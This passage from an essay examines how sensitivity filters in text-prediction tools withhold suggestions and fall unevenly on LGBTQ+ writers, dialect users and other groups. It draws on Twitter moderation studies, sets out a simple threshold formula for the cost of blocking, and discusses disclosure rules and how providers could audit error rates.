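People who learn that software penalises certain words may stop using them, which is a loss to readers as well as writers. Ramnath Chellappa and Jonathan Gomez Martinez of Emory University looked for this effect on Twitter, which relied more on automated moderation after the pandemic sent its staff home in early 2020. Goizueta Business School's *Is AI Censoring Us?* summarises their study. They followed 2,751 users from January to May 2020, including 1,224 who identified themselves as LGBTQ+ in their profiles. The data covered 1.8 million tweets and 2 million replies from before, during and after the change.

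Use of reclaimed language by LGBTQ+ users fell by 27%. The researchers argue that this is a loss because affectionate insults create a sense of community and help people prepare for hostility from outsiders.

The timing fits their explanation, but the pandemic also changed what people talked about and how often they saw their friends. If the language of the other 1,527 users changed just as much, moderation of LGBTQ+ vocabulary would be a less likely cause, but Goizueta's article gives no comparable figure for them. Also, if the data left out tweets that Twitter had removed, part of the 27% would reflect deletions rather than people choosing milder words.

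Another Twitter study suggests that people don't always change how they write when their posts are removed. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) randomly reported posts that broke the rules on hateful conduct, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The users who wrote them were no less active afterwards and no less likely to post hate again. However, people who post hate may well react differently from people who tease their friends, and a single report is a much weaker signal than a platform-wide change.

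Withheld suggestions are even less certain to have that effect. Twitter could delete a finished post or suspend the account, and users could learn from what happened to their friends. Withholding a suggestion carries no penalty, and the writer can still send the sentence. Most writers also don't know the filter exists, so they can't adapt to it. The 27% is therefore not an estimate of a keyboard filter's effect, but a classifier that can't tell a friendly "queer" from a hostile one can make the same mistake in either product.

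A filter might still change people's wording without frightening them. In Arnold and colleagues' study, caption writers tended to use the words they were offered, so a keyboard that suggests "friend" but never "queer" may gradually change how people write. Nobody appears to have tested this by turning a sensitivity filter on for some writers and off for others.

There is better evidence that people hold back when they know software is involved. Within two weeks, Weinberg noticed that he was swearing less and avoiding certain jokes because he knew the app was storing his words. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. One of the Black participants in the interview study avoids using AI on subjects that explicitly relate to her race. She wouldn't ask ChatGPT for a lesson plan on Black history because she expects it to leave out the consequences of events. Both cases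 show that distrust can keep people from using a tool, though neither person was reacting to a filter. A provider that looked only at blocked suggestions would not detect this avoidance.

### Abuse that gets through

When a filter misses an insult, the writer may be the first to see it. If she accepts the suggestion, the reader sees it too and may reasonably blame her. One participant in the interview study received racist rhetoric from a chatbot soon after his employer added it to the work chat. He concluded that racist white people had played a leading part in building it. He may have been wrong about the developers, but he lost trust in the product, and the experience hurt him more than a few extra keystrokes would have.

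The groups that lose suggestions to over-filtering often also face more abuse. Good Morning America reported on a 2022 survey in which 66% of LGBTQ+ people said they had experienced online harassment, compared with 38% of others. A gay man may therefore want a filter that blocks insults about him but resent one that treats "gay" as an insult.

Evidence from Twitter suggests that weaker moderation lets through at least slightly more abuse. Koo, Lukito and colleagues (2025) analysed 323,440 tweets about LGBTQIA+ people over six months around Elon Musk's takeover, after which the company quickly dismantled much of its moderation. Tweets with toxicity, insults and threats increased slightly in the following three months. The takeover may also have changed who was posting, so moderation doesn't necessarily explain the whole increase. The study also looked at people's own posts, whereas an unfiltered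 predictor can suggest an insult to someone who had no intention of writing one.

### Is a missing suggestion a harm?

The case for strict filtering is that the two kinds of error are so unequal. A writer who doesn't get a suggestion can type the word, while a slur on the screen can hurt her, and can hurt someone else if she sends it by mistake. Let H be the harm of showing an offensive suggestion, L the loss from withholding a harmless one, and p the probability that a given suggestion is offensive. On average, withholding it does less damage if

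p × H > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (L + H)

If showing an offensive suggestion is 99 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the provider should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being offensive, even though most of the text it blocks would be harmless.

However, the right cut-off depends on who is typing. For the device user in the earlier example, a missing completion loses her 20 times as much time. If L is 20 times as large and H stays the same, the cut-off rises from 1% to about 17%. If other people read her screen, making an offensive suggestion twice as harmful, the cut-off falls to about 9%. These weights are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but a provider that uses one cut-off for everyone in effect assumes that L and H are the same for everyone.

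The formula also treats each suggestion separately, but the objection to filtering is largely that losses accumulate. Someone who writes 30 harmless messages a day, 1% of which trigger the filter, loses suggestions about 110 times a year. If her dialect or her subject raises the rate to 10%, she loses them about 1,100 times. Each loss is still trivial, but she gets a worse product than her colleagues for the same price, and doesn't know it. A provider can't justify that by saying she can type the words herself, because everyone can, and the product is meant to save people from having to.

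People also disagree about whether unequal filtering is unfair. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship?*, platforms moderate conservative and populist content more because it breaks their rules more often, so unequal results can reflect differences in behaviour. But when platforms restrict content that breaks no rules, the burden falls overwhelmingly on marginalised groups, such as people of colour, LGBTQ+ people, religious minorities and women. A false positive in a text predictor is the second kind of case, because the writer has done nothing wrong.

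Withholding a suggestion is therefore a harm, though usually a small one, and how much filtering is justified depends on the product. On a phone keyboard, most suggestions are single words and most people write to friends and family. Blocking slurs as new suggestions does very little harm there, but blocking words such as "lesbian" or "Muslim" offers little protection and affects the same people every day. The keyboard can also start suggesting a word once the user has typed it several times.

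An offensive phrase in a work email can get the writer fired and hurt a colleague who never chose to use the software, so it makes sense to check each proposed continuation strictly. Turning off suggestions for the whole message is harder to defend because it penalises people whose work involves sensitive subjects, such as a personnel officer summarising a harassment complaint or a nurse arranging chemotherapy.

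A story-writing tool needs the most freedom. Villains threaten people, and a novel about racism may need a racist's dialogue. The writer will also probably revise the text before anyone else reads it, which lowers H. If the filter wrongly blocks a continuation, she may lose a scene instead of a word. This could matter most to writers whose subjects filters already misjudge. In a law article, Waldman argues that the moderation of sexual content disproportionately silences queer expression and makes social media into "straight spaces". The article is about published posts, but a story tool that continues a kiss between a man and a woman and stops at one between two men would have much the same effect, before there was anything to publish. The tool should still refuse some material, such as sexual content about children, and its makers could tell the writer when it does.

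### Who could notice

A writer can't easily tell whether her suggestions are biased or unfairly filtered, because she sees only her own and would have to compare them with those shown to someone writing the same sentence about a different group. Typing speed doesn't help much either. Frisch and colleagues warn that a high typing rate can hide an AAC user's loss of autonomy, because she may be accepting fast suggestions that don't say quite what she meant. They recommend asking users to compose text they suspect will be difficult for the system. Researchers could test a filter the same way, by asking people to write about parts of their lives they expect it to block.

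Social media users are better able to challenge filtering than users of text prediction, who can't appeal against a missing suggestion they never knew about. When Meta removes a post, its author can at least find out and contest the decision. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, took up a case about reclaimed slurs as an example of over-moderating people from persecuted minorities, and considered whether Meta should restore the post.

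Disclosure law follows the same division. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Standard templates for these reports took effect in July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. But the duties concern user-provided content, so they don't obviously cover a suggestion that a company's software withholds. A breakdown by official language would also miss differences between dialects, and between groups who write in the same language.

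Telling writers each time a suggestion is withheld would be the most direct remedy, but it could also do harm. If "suggestion withheld: sensitive content" appeared whenever a woman mentioned her wife, she would get the same message that the interview participants saw in the red line. A better design would keep a private record that writers can open when they want to, with a count of withheld suggestions, the reason for each, and a way to report mistakes or change the setting. AAC users, who may depend on a carer to configure the device, should be able to open that record without the carer's permission.

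Individual records still wouldn't show whether one group loses more suggestions than another. Only the provider can easily compare the same messages with the filter on and off, and providers seldom publish error rates by group. They could measure these rates without inferring each user's race, religion or sexuality, which they have a fair reason not to do. They could pay volunteers from different groups, including AAC users, to donate ordinary messages and describe themselves, then publish how often each version of the filter withholds a harmless suggestion from each group. Outsiders could then check whether an update had helped some writers at the expense of others.
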